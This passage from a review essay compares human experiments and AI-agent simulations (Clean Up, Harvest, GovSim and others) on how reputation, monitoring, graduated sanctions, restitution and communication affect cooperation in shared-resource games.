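where $c_{\text{self}}$ is the amount the agent cleaned and $\bar{c}$ the group average. The values of α were around 2.7 and those of β around 0.18. An agent that cleaned two units less than average therefore lost 5.4, while one that cleaned two units more lost 0.36. The penalty is part of the agent's own reward, so it applies even if no other agent shuns or punishes a low contributor. In the anonymous condition, the agents received corrupted information about contributions.

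The model's agents responded to identifiability in the same direction as people did, but more strongly, particularly in turn-taking. The published test statistics imply that identifiability accounts for about 78% of the variation in the agents' contributions that nothing else in the analysis explains, compared with 39% for people. For turn-taking, the figures are 71% and 9%.

Visibility works in the model because the agents are designed to avoid being seen to contribute less than others. Hughes and colleagues note that most learning algorithms do not cooperate in Clean Up, and they do not claim that reputation is necessarily why people cooperate in it. The human experiment also changed whether players could recognise each other and whether they could see each other's contributions at the same time. Pollution built up at the same rate throughout, so it is unclear whether being identifiable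 helps as much when the orchard is harder to keep productive.

### Gossip among harvesters

In Clean Up, every identifiable player's record was public. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva let information spread through ten Harvest agents at different distances. Each agent formed opinions, from −1 to 1, of the agents it could see. It lowered its opinion of an agent that ate one of the last two apples in view, and raised its opinion of one that stood next to such an apple and did not eat it. If it saw no apples, it lowered its opinion of every agent in sight. Shooting an agent in good standing also counted against the shooter.

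Agents then averaged their opinions with those of others within a set radius. Suppose Ann has seen Bob strip a patch and rates him −0.8, while three others have seen nothing and rate him 0. After they share opinions, all four rate him −0.2. The average rating is unchanged, but all four now have reason to distrust Bob. The game displays agents with a negative rating in red, so the number who see Bob in red rises from one to four.

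Each agent's reward was its apples plus its reputation, which was the average of the other agents' recent ratings of it. The table summarises the results, with returns that count only apples.

| How far opinions spread | Return per agent | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | rose to about 67, then fell to about 50 | apples eaten ever earlier in the episode |
| Not at all | above 110 | timing of the harvest varied widely between runs |
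| To nearby agents | above 110 | later, more consistent harvests; equality stayed high |
| To everyone | above 110, the highest | latest harvests, but less equality |

Most of the gain appeared even when agents did not share their opinions of each other. Their reward still depended on everyone's average opinion of them, and at each step a perfect reputation added as much reward as one apple. Rewarding agents for a good reputation seems to have mattered more than gossip, which mainly made the harvests more sustainable and consistent. When opinions reached everyone, agents also aimed more of their shots at those with bad reputations, which Wu and Silva suggest may explain the loss of equality.

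The agents reported their opinions honestly, and the researchers decided in advance which behaviour was antisocial. If the orchard regrew more slowly, those rules could penalise careful agents. They would more often find themselves on bare ground, and every agent nearby would lower its opinion of them. The researchers did not vary regrowth, so the experiment does not show how much this would matter.

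Language-model agents can also gossip in words. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which agents form views of themselves and others from direct encounters and gossip. They strengthen ties with reputable partners and cut ties with disreputable ones. An agent with a bad reputation therefore loses partners, whereas in Clean Up a bad reputation only lowered the agent's own reward. This gives self-interested agents a reason to care about their reputation, but it also means that RepuNet combines monitoring with a form of exclusion.

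### Does monitoring work by itself?

None of the field trials tested monitoring without discussion or penalties. Christensen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the patrols from that of the meetings, and the Ugandan villages already had graduated sanctions. GovSim likewise combines public catch reports with discussion.

*Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment comparing a rule that made players share information with two schemes that let them choose. One of the voluntary schemes could lead to lower average extraction than the compulsory one. More disclosure therefore does not always reduce extraction, perhaps because a player who chooses to reveal a small harvest also signals a willingness to cooperate. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite other experiments in which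 discussion reduced harvesting more when users had full information about the resource and each other's harvests, so much of monitoring's effect may come from giving people facts to discuss.

None of these studies varied monitoring and supply together, either. The Ugandan trial comes closest to testing the effect of need. Monitoring worked no better or worse for households that had lost income or had few alternatives to forest products, but its overall effect was near zero, so there was little to compare. Researchers could test the question directly with the energy-reserve experiment by showing half of the groups at each demand-to-yield ratio, 1.0 and 1.2, what each household had drawn and keeping everything else the same.

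### What a log leaves out

For AI agents, the cost of patrols largely disappears, because the program that runs them can record every withdrawal. Such a log identifies who took what, but it does not show whether that was too much. Suppose that the GovSim lake has already fallen to 80 tons and its five fishers take 10 tons each, the amount that would keep a full lake full:

| Stock at the start of the month | Catch per fisher | Stock a month later |
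|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 80 | 10 | 60 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |

The log entries are identical in all three rows, but the catch is sustainable only in the first. Slower regrowth has the same effect. The energy reserve could sustain the households' full draws at a ratio of 0.8 but not at 1.2.

Whether a catch is excessive also depends on what the others take. If one fisher takes 14 tons from a fully stocked lake and the other four take 9 each, the total is 50 and the stock recovers, even though one fisher has taken more than an equal share. If all five take 12, the stock shrinks even though no one has taken more than the others. A large catch may also reflect a large need, and a log of the lake omits fish caught elsewhere, just as the monitors in Uganda missed trees cut away from their paths. To detect overuse automatically, a program needs an allowance for each user that falls as the stock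 or its regrowth falls, and the log alone is not enough to decide how to divide the total between users with different needs.

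## Sanctions and how severe they should be

When monitoring identifies a user who takes too much, the group has to decide how to respond. The ten herders in the pasture example agreed to end restraint for good after a single breach. Ostrom found that lasting communities tend instead to use graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious violations. Small first penalties do less damage when a group accuses the wrong person. It is less clear whether escalating penalties work better than a fixed, moderate one.

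### One false accusation

Suppose herders mistake the effects of a dry season for an extra cow and wrongly accuse an honest neighbour. Permanent retaliation costs each of the ten herders 50 euros every season. If the group wrongly accuses each herder in 2% of seasons, the chance of at least one false accusation is 18% a season. The agreement lasts about five and a half seasons on average, even if nobody cheats.

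The herders could instead set a fine that depends on the offender's record:

$$F(n) = 10 \times 3^n$$

Here n is the number of violations the group has recorded against that herder in the past five seasons. The first four fines are 10, 30, 90 and 270 euros. The wrongly accused herder pays 10 euros once, and her record is clean again after five seasons. A herder who does add a cow every season, and whom the group always catches, gains 75 euros in the first season and 55 in the second, then loses 5 in the third and 185 in the fourth.

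| Response to a violation | Cost of one false accusation to the accused | Cost to each other herder | Result of cheating once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 50 euros every season | 50 euros every season | gain of 85, then a loss of 50 every season |
| Flat fine of 90 euros | 90 euros once | none | loss of 5 |
| Fine that starts at 10 euros | 10 euros once | none | gain of 75 |

The agreement survives a false accusation under either fine, so most of the improvement over permanent retaliation comes from limiting the penalty, whether or not it rises with repeat offences. Starting the fine at 10 euros saves a wrongly accused herder another 80 euros, but it also lets a calculating herder profit from two offences, and do so again once their record is clean.

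The case for starting with small fines therefore depends on factors this calculation leaves out. An innocent herder may be unable to pay 90 euros in a dry year, which is also when false accusations are most likely. She may resent the fine so much that she stops limiting her grazing. A small fine may be enough for conditional cooperators, who mainly need to know that the group has noticed the violation.

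### Catching offenders or punishing them harder

A fine deters a selfish user only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Li and colleagues write this condition, in slightly different symbols, as

$$dF > T - R$$

where d is the chance of catching an offender, F the fine, and T − R what a user gains by cheating while the others hold back. For the herders, this gain is 85 euros. If they catch half of all offenders, the fine must exceed 170 euros, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 850. Li and colleagues take this as a theoretical basis for graduated sanctions, because close monitoring allows smaller fines. But the condition only justifies small fines in well-monitored groups. It gives no reason for fines to rise with each offence.

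Raising the fine may not even reduce cheating if users decide for themselves how much to monitor. Li and colleagues describe an irrigation game by Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer has a turn at the canal and can steal water worth B. The next farmer in line can check at a cost C. A check detects theft with probability μ, in which case the thief pays a fine F and the checker gains a reward V, such as recovered water. Usually neither farmer has one best action, so both vary what they do. In a simple version of the game, the equilibrium rates are

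$$\text{theft} = \frac{C}{\mu V}, \qquad \text{checking} = \frac{B}{\mu F}$$

With B = 10, C = 2, V = 8, μ = 0.5 and a fine of 40, the first farmer steals in half of all turns and the second checks in half. Doubling the fine halves the checking but leaves the theft rate unchanged, because theft depends on how worthwhile checking is. If the fine stayed at 40 and a drought doubled the value of both the stolen and the recovered water, theft would fall to a quarter of turns and the second farmer would check every time. Scarcity can therefore strengthen enforcement if the monitor benefits from catching a thief.

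### Evidence from the field

The field evidence for graduated sanctions is positive but fairly weak. In the review by Cox and colleagues, most of the relevant cases supported them, but by a smaller margin than for monitoring the resource and its users. Some of the supporting cases may be communities that failed and had no sanctions at all. The review therefore does not separate the benefit of graduated sanctions from the benefit of having any sanctions.

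Lenient sanctions may also be a result of compliance rather than its cause, since a community with few offenders has little need for harsh penalties. The Ugandan villages in the monitoring trial were losing forest quickly despite their graduated sanctions. The effect of a penalty may depend on who imposes it. In the Ethiopian forest game, imposed sanctions weakened voluntary restraint when trees were plentiful.

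### A lake with inspections, penalties and votes

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishing model that combines punishment with several of Ostrom's other principles. They ran it first with agents that follow simple rules and then with language models. Ten agents share a lake that can hold 300 fish. In each round, an agent chooses a fishing effort e between 0 and 1 and catches

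$$h = \alpha e S$$

where S is the stock and α the efficiency of fishing. The remaining fish then regrow by the logistic rule.

Each agent picks another at random and inspects it with some probability. If the inspected agent caught more than the group's limit, the inspector may punish it. An agent's wealth W changes to

$$W' = W + h - c - \kappa B - \beta V$$

where c is the amount it must eat. B is 1 if the agent punished someone, which costs κ, and V is 1 if someone punished the agent, which costs β. An agent whose wealth falls below zero starves. Suppose all agents inspect with probability one half and punish half of the violations they find. An offender then has about a 22% chance of punishment in a round, so a penalty of 10 costs it 2.2 on average.

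Agents also imitate successful peers. Agent i compares itself with a random agent k and copies k's effort, inspection rate and preferred limit with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta(\bar{W}_k - \bar{W}_i)}}$$

where the barred terms are recent average payoffs and δ sets how strongly agents favour higher ones. Small random changes to the copied values keep new strategies appearing. Finally, every agent proposes a limit on individual catches, and the median proposal becomes the group's limit for the next round.

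Two features of the rule-based runs favour punishment. Inspectors never misjudge a catch, and the punisher's cost κ is listed as zero, which removes the problem of who will bear it. The penalty β is also the same for an agent's tenth offence as for its first.

### Punishment, growth and the starting population

In some runs with penalties of 10 and 14, Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off after 15 rounds. Cooperation then declined rapidly, and the agents depleted the lake sooner than in runs where punishment continued. The researchers also varied the penalty from 2 to 18 and the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.8, with 100 runs for each combination. Stronger penalties generally lengthened survival when the growth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75, though not linearly.

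The starting limits may explain why penalties helped mainly at moderate growth rates. Agents initially preferred limits between 2 and 8 fish, so a typical first vote would allow about 5 each, or 50 in total. At a growth rate of 0.2, the maximum sustainable yield is only 15 fish a round, so agents could obey the limit and still overfish. At a growth rate of 0.8, the yield is 60, so the lake could support the full 50. Enforcement matters most between these extremes, unless votes move the limit quickly.

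In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared altruistic, selfish and mixed groups. They drew the agents' starting values from these ranges:

| | Altruistic agents | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing effort | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Preferred limit per agent | 4 to 8 | 10 to 14 |
| Chance of punishing a violation | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

At a growth rate of 0.2, altruistic groups survived longest. At 0.6, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, some of which starved because they caught too little. A group's survival time ends when its first agent starves, so a group can fail while the lake still has plenty of fish.

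Gupta and colleagues describe altruistic agents as more willing to punish, but the parameters in the table make them less willing. The altruists' success under slow growth therefore probably came from fishing less. The three starting values changed together, so we cannot tell from this comparison what punishment contributed.

### The same lake with language models

In the language-model runs, Gupta and colleagues gave each agent a starting belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The models chose their effort, decided whom to punish, if anyone, and proposed and voted on a norm in words. They judged violations themselves instead of comparing catches with a number. They did not copy strategies directly but could learn from what they saw of their peers' effort and payoffs. Each of the seven models played ten runs per condition,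 and each run lasted up to 50 rounds.

At a growth rate of 0.2, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started with altruistic beliefs, while smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. The differences between models were modest, and only the one between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B was significant. At a growth rate of 0.6, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit and survived significantly longer than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds.

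The groups' norms may partly explain DeepSeek-R1's success. In the published examples, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o began by recommending full effort. The DeepSeek-R1 group had cut this to 0.6 by round 10, but the GPT-4o group took until round 30. The DeepSeek-R1 norm included penalties only at round 50.

Gupta and colleagues also tested three models with voting, social learning or both removed. Groups with neither survived for an average of 16.2 rounds, and groups with only social learning for 17.6, compared with a mean of 21.0. Groups that voted on a norm but could not learn from peers lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 if they started out selfish. Social learning may have done harm because the agents that do best in the short run are often those that overfish. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups survived for only 16.7 rounds, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models.

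Every version of this test included punishment, so the test shows the value of a shared norm but not of punishment itself. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in runs with rule-based agents.

### Learning whom to punish

Gupta and colleagues programmed their rule-based agents to punish only those who broke the limit. Reinforcement-learning agents have no such instruction, and in the Harvest orchard they learned to tag rivals regardless of how much each had eaten. Tagging protected the apples by removing harvesters, but it was not a working sanction, because a sanction has to depend on what its target did.

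In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn which behaviour their group punishes from a public record. Whenever one agent was close enough to hit another with a beam, the record included what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent received a small bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it did not. The researchers did not specify which behaviour was wrong.

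In one of the two test games, agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster as its share of the field increased, so the group did best by settling on one colour. Half the agents preferred to eat red berries and half green, and all gained more from eating than from planting. The second game was a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, where agents had to agree which kind to clean. An agent's colour showed what it had last planted or cleaned, and turned grey after it ate.

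Agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more reward in both games than agents without it, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished about as often as the others in the berry game and more often in the pollution game. The gain therefore came from punishing different behaviour. In the berry game, for example, they were less likely to punish agents that planted the dominant colour than agents that planted nothing.

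Reliable enforcement can support an arbitrary rule as well as a useful one. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early chance events had led them to punish anyone who planted another colour. Vinitsky and colleagues cite related 2022 work by Köster and colleagues on "silly rules", norms that are neither directly harmful nor helpful. Köster and colleagues gave agents a ready-made classifier and found that it could help them learn to enforce and obey rules.

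Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than those with the full record. The researchers also had to stop the classifiers from learning partway through training, because otherwise earnings rose early and then fell. This may be because once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops labelling it as an offence. A fixed classifier could miss overharvesting in a commons whose regrowth slows, because catches that were once harmless would become excessive. Neither game included such a change.

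### Punishment without better cooperation

Language-model agents can carry out a punishment strategy that researchers assign to them. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents reliably followed strategies that required them to punish defectors and agents that failed to punish. Defectors took over by the second round when the instructions gave no explicit punishment values, while higher penalties led agents to adopt cooperative strategies. Agents have more difficulty deciding for themselves when and whom to punish.

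Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared language models with people in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token in the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In one version, players can then punish each other, spending 1 token for every 3 they take from another player. In human experiments, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open family of models, with size measured in billions of parameters.

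| Model size | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Whom agents punished more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | high contributors, slightly |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | high contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | no clear pattern |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | high contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | high contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | low contributors |

Contributions fell slightly at every model size. Punishing generous players gives them a reason to contribute less, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because contributions fell most in the 3-billion model, which punished without a clear target, and fell a little even in the largest model, which punished low contributors. The agents did not seem to be retaliating, since being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next. Calling the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made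 no consistent difference.

Another possibility is that these agents hardly respond to what happens during a game, in which case penalties would do little to change their behavior. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. However, Teo's analysis program recorded a zero whenever it could not read a punishment decision, so the agents may have punished more than the results show. The models also belong to one older family, and stronger models may behave differently.

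*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports a similar result for a shared resource in a study of 41 open models. Ten agents in two groups of five drew on a pool of 100 tokens. Each agent could take up to 10, and the agents shared triple whatever was left. In one version, they could also spend 1 token to take 2 from a member of their own group.

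Kumar and colleagues scored play from 0, the best outcome for everyone, to 1, the selfish outcome. After they accounted for differences between models and prompts, scores were about 0.05 higher, or slightly more selfish, in the version with sanctions. Agents could not punish members of the other group, which may have limited the benefit of restraining their own group. The shared pool did not regrow, so the experiment tests restraint in using it but not recovery from depletion.

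### Choosing rewards over punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents joined either an institution where members could reward and punish each other or one where they could not. Each agent then contributed up to 20 tokens to its institution's fund, which multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among members. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment.

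| Players | Average contribution | Chose the institution with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished each other. All the models gave more rewards than punishments. This loses the group fewer tokens, because a reward moves a token between players, while a punishment destroys four. Rewards might not work as well against a determined free-rider, who can keep everything and ignore the rewards.

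Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length, such as o1-mini, generally cooperated less. Kumar and colleagues did not find this pattern in their much larger set of open models, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general.

Choosing the institution with sanctions also did not guarantee cooperation. The o3-mini agents in the table always chose it but contributed only about half of their tokens. The experiment does not show how much the sanctions themselves raised contributions, because agents picked their own institution and cooperative models may have been more willing to join.

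### Returning the catch

Returning an illegal catch repairs some of the damage to the resource, which a fine does not. *Restitution Over Deterrence* compares such measures in a fishery of language-model agents. A single greedy outsider reduced the stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure generally failed to prevent this. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the water, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

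The timing of restitution might matter in the GovSim lake. If a fisher returns 10 tons of fish before regrowth, they become 20 tons by the next month, provided the lake has room. If the fisher returns them a month later, the lake has lost that growth, and a low stock may even fall below the level from which it can recover. Restitution also limits the harm of a false accusation, because an honest fisher loses one month's catch and keeps the right to fish. But that loss can still be severe for someone who needs the catch to survive.

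### Do AI agents need penalties that grow?

None of these AI experiments tests graduated sanctions separately from punishment in general. Gupta and colleagues used a flat penalty. *Restitution Over Deterrence* compares different kinds of sanction, and Dante's *From Swords to Syntax* (2025) compares language-model agents in a commons with and without sanctions. Agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' games faced a penalty that grew. A first hit froze an agent for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit before the mark faded removed the agent for 25 steps and deducted 10 points. But this rule applied in every run, so its effect is unknown.

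One experiment suggests that language models are reluctant to impose a severe penalty without earlier steps. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, asked models to vote on removing a member of a fishing community. Approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when the ballot stated that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposal had. The models may have objected to the lack of a warning, or only to the lack of a violation or evidence.

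Growing penalties may also serve a different purpose for AI agents than for people. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with penalties that rise from warnings to limits on how often an agent may act, then suspensions and bans. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks cannot learn from a warning, but the warning may prompt the person or company running the agent to fix it. Limiting the agent's activity still contains the damage. Penalties for such agents should perhaps move quickly from warnings to limits, in case nobody receives the warnings.

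Researchers could test graduated sanctions in the GovSim lake by adding errors to the catch reports at a known rate. Some groups would use a flat fine and others a fine that grows with each offence, both set so that an honest fisher loses the same amount on average. Repeating the comparison with slower regrowth would show whether leniency towards first offences does too much harm when the lake can tolerate little overfishing.

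## Communication and agreed limits

Before a group can punish overfishing, its members have to agree on how much is too much, and the obvious way to do that is to talk. Experiments with people have repeatedly found that talking helps, even when nobody can enforce the promises made. This contradicts standard economic theory, which predicts that such promises, known as "cheap talk", achieve nothing because a selfish user can promise to hold back and then take as much as before. Talking also helps some language-model agents, although much of the benefit may come from learning a single number.

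### Promises with and without fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared agreements alone, fines alone and the two together. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, set out the payoffs. Each of eight people receives 10 or 25 tokens per round and decides how many to invest in a shared resource. The rest earn a fixed 5 cents each. If the group invests X tokens in total, it gains

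$$18X - 0.25X^2$$

cents more than it would by leaving the resource alone. The gain peaks at 324 cents when X is 36. Selfish players invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in total, and gain only 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. Above 72 tokens the group loses money. Groups with 10 tokens per person can invest at most 80, while those with 25 can invest 200 and do far more damage. The resource starts afresh every round, so players can overcrowd it but not deplete it.

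Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the share of the maximum gain that groups achieved:

| Rules | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 37% | −3% |
| Discussion before every round | nearly 100% | 62% |
| Fines only | not tested | 39% before the cost of fines |
| One discussion, then fines | not tested | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines |
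| Group agreed its own limit and fines | not tested | 93% |

The −3% appears to be the result that Chapman's review gives as 3.2%, without the minus sign.

People who could not talk to each other used rules of thumb, such as investing more after a round with good returns. Investment rose until returns fell sharply, then dropped and rose again. Peter Deadman later programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb and found the same pattern.

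In the discussion experiments, participants sat facing each other and agreed how much to invest, then returned to their computers to decide in private. Afterwards they learned only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had broken the agreement but not who. Even so, participants with 10 tokens broke it in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. With 25 tokens, which made breaking it more tempting, the rate was 13%. Participants scolded the unknown offender at the next discussion. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make that person keep to the agreement again.

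In the experiments with fines, participants saw what each person had invested and could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. They often fined each other, mostly targeting the heaviest investors. A few people who had been fined seem to have taken revenge on light investors, whom they suspected of fining them. The fees and fines used up everything the group had gained from greater restraint.

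The last row of the table comes from experienced participants who could decide whether to have fines. Four of the six groups adopted a limit and a scale of fines, and broke the limit in only 4% of decisions. The two groups without their own rules achieved 56% of the maximum, with a defection rate of 42%. Groups that can agree on rules may be more cooperative anyway, so this comparison probably overstates the effect of the rules.

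### When the resource regrows

Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, tested communication and punishment with a resource that people could deplete. Thirty-three groups of five people moved around an on-screen grid, collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. Regrowth depended on the density of the remaining tokens, much as in Harvest. A group could collect about 665 tokens in a four-minute period if it kept the grid half full until near the end, but little more than the 210 it started with if it grabbed everything.

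Every group played six periods. In three consecutive periods, participants could text each other before the period, punish each other during it, or both, depending on the group. Punishing someone cost one token and took two from the other person. In the other three periods, participants could do neither. Some groups had these options first and others had them last.

Groups with neither option emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in their second and third periods than in their first. The study's regression gives these estimates for groups that started with neither option:

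| Third period with these rules | Tokens harvested |
|---|---|
| No talk, no punishment | 269 |
| Punishment only | 263 |
| Talk only | 442 |

When groups talked, they often agreed not to harvest for a set time so that the tokens could multiply. After they lost the chance to talk, they harvested almost as much as before. Groups that had been able to both talk and punish did worse once they could do neither, but only if they had punished someone. Janssen and colleagues conclude that using punishment erodes agreements. Another possibility is that groups with weak agreements had more reason to punish.

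Punishment without talk failed partly because it was hard to interpret. A player who lost two tokens could not tell whether it was for taking too many, moving too fast or harvesting in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down if the group had been able to talk, but otherwise behaved no differently from anyone else. Fear of retaliation also discouraged people from punishing when they could not talk. Players who could talk did not mention this fear, and mostly punished others for breaking agreements.

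### Why cheap talk is worth something

Other experiments have found the same effect. Falk and colleagues cite David Sally's review of more than 100 experiments, in which communication raised cooperation by about 45% on average in games played once and 40% in repeated games. The form of communication can matter too. Kopelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which e-mail worked as well as face-to-face meetings for simple tasks, but less well for complex ones.

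Falk and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which some people dislike unequal outcomes. Person i, who earns $\pi_i$ in a group of n, has the utility

$$U_i = \pi_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(\pi_j - \pi_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(\pi_i - \pi_j, 0)$$

where α measures how much the person dislikes earning less than others and β how much they dislike earning more. Someone with a high β would rather hold back than exploit people who are holding back. If everyone is like this, restraint and overuse can both be equilibria, and talking helps the group settle on restraint.

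However, a single purely selfish member rules out an equilibrium in which everyone holds back equally. If a quarter of people are purely selfish, only about 10% of groups of eight have no such member. Yet the 10-token groups that talked earned close to the maximum on average, so most of them must have held back. Choosing between equilibria therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Some otherwise selfish people probably keep promises or dislike being scolded. Janssen wrote in *Science paper* (2010), a blog post about the token-grid experiment, that the team was not sure of the precise reason for the lasting effect.

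### GovSim in 2024

Language-model agents can also talk, and Piatti and colleagues used GovSim to test whether talking helps them. Each month, five copies of the same model privately decide how many tons of fish to catch. The program carries out all five decisions at once and publishes the catches. The agents then discuss whatever they like before the remaining fish double. A run lasts at most 12 months. In two other scenarios, the agents are shepherds on a shared pasture or factory owners who pollute a shared river, but the arithmetic is the same.

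The researchers ran each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, the most of any model. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1, while most of the others never succeeded. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

Many of the weaker models emptied the resource in the first month. The agents fish before they first talk, so these groups had no chance to agree on a limit. The survival rate therefore depends heavily on how much a model takes before any discussion.

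Piatti and colleagues measured the effect of communication by removing the discussions for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Overuse, the share of catches above the sustainable amount per agent, rose by 22% (probably percentage points). In most conversations, agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable level. Some models, including GPT-4-turbo, tended to propose limits lower than necessary.

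The agents' conversations were more polite than those in the human experiments. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the agents' statements as negotiation, 45% as information and only 1% as excuses or punishment. These percentages are approximate, as a human checker agreed with only 72 of 100 sampled labels. An agent that had overfished usually avoided the subject, although the others expressed concern.

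Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established group could cope with a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to develop a norm before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3% (5 of 15), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Equality fell more clearly, from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

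### A reproduction in 2025

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario with some of the original models, using three runs for each, and with several new ones. They also repeated a second experiment from the GovSim study, which tested what Piatti and colleagues call universalization, or judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. The program told each agent that the fish would decline next month if everyone took more than a stated amount, which it recalculated from the current stock.

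| Model | Months survived, without and with stated limit | Tons per fisher, without and with stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 → 12 | 120 → 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 → 12 | 119 → 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 71 → 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 → 12 | 20 → 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 → 12 | 29 → 89 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 → 12 | 23 → 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 → 6.7 | 27 → 51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 → 1 | 33 → 20 |

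GPT-4-turbo reached the maximum possible catch of 120 tons per fisher even without the stated limit, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the new models, came close. The scores look better than the 2024 survival rates partly because they cover only fishing, which was the easiest of the three scenarios. In the original study, the stated limit lengthened survival by four months on average across models and scenarios.

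### Arithmetic, quotas, promises and pressure

By talking, members of a group might work out how much the resource can bear, agree on a quota, promise to keep to it, or put pressure on those who do not. A stated limit gives them the first of these without any discussion, and the first month is the cleanest test of its effect because nobody has spoken yet. Without a stated limit, the GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons each in that month, which emptied the lake. Knowing the limit was enough to prevent this collapse. The agents who were given it must have caught exactly 10 tons each that month, because their final catch was the maximum of 120.

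GPT-4o's results also suggest that its agents had trouble with the arithmetic. Without the stated limit, they preserved the lake by catching far too little, which greed alone would not explain. When the limit was stated, their catch rose by more than 60%.

Giving agents the limit still does not test arithmetic alone, because all five receive the same number, which also suggests a quota. Wording also affects the results. Curvo and colleagues created a mathematically equivalent scenario in which housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unliveable. Most models that had failed at fishing now succeeded without being given a limit. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents were averse to losses. Another possibility is that some models tend to choose large numbers, which would make them overfish in the first scenario but remove enough rubbish in the second.

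The human experiments provide better evidence about promises. Participants with 10 tokens kept 95% of their promises, even though nobody could identify who had broken one. Knowing the best total investment does not explain this, because a selfish person who knows it still gains by investing more.

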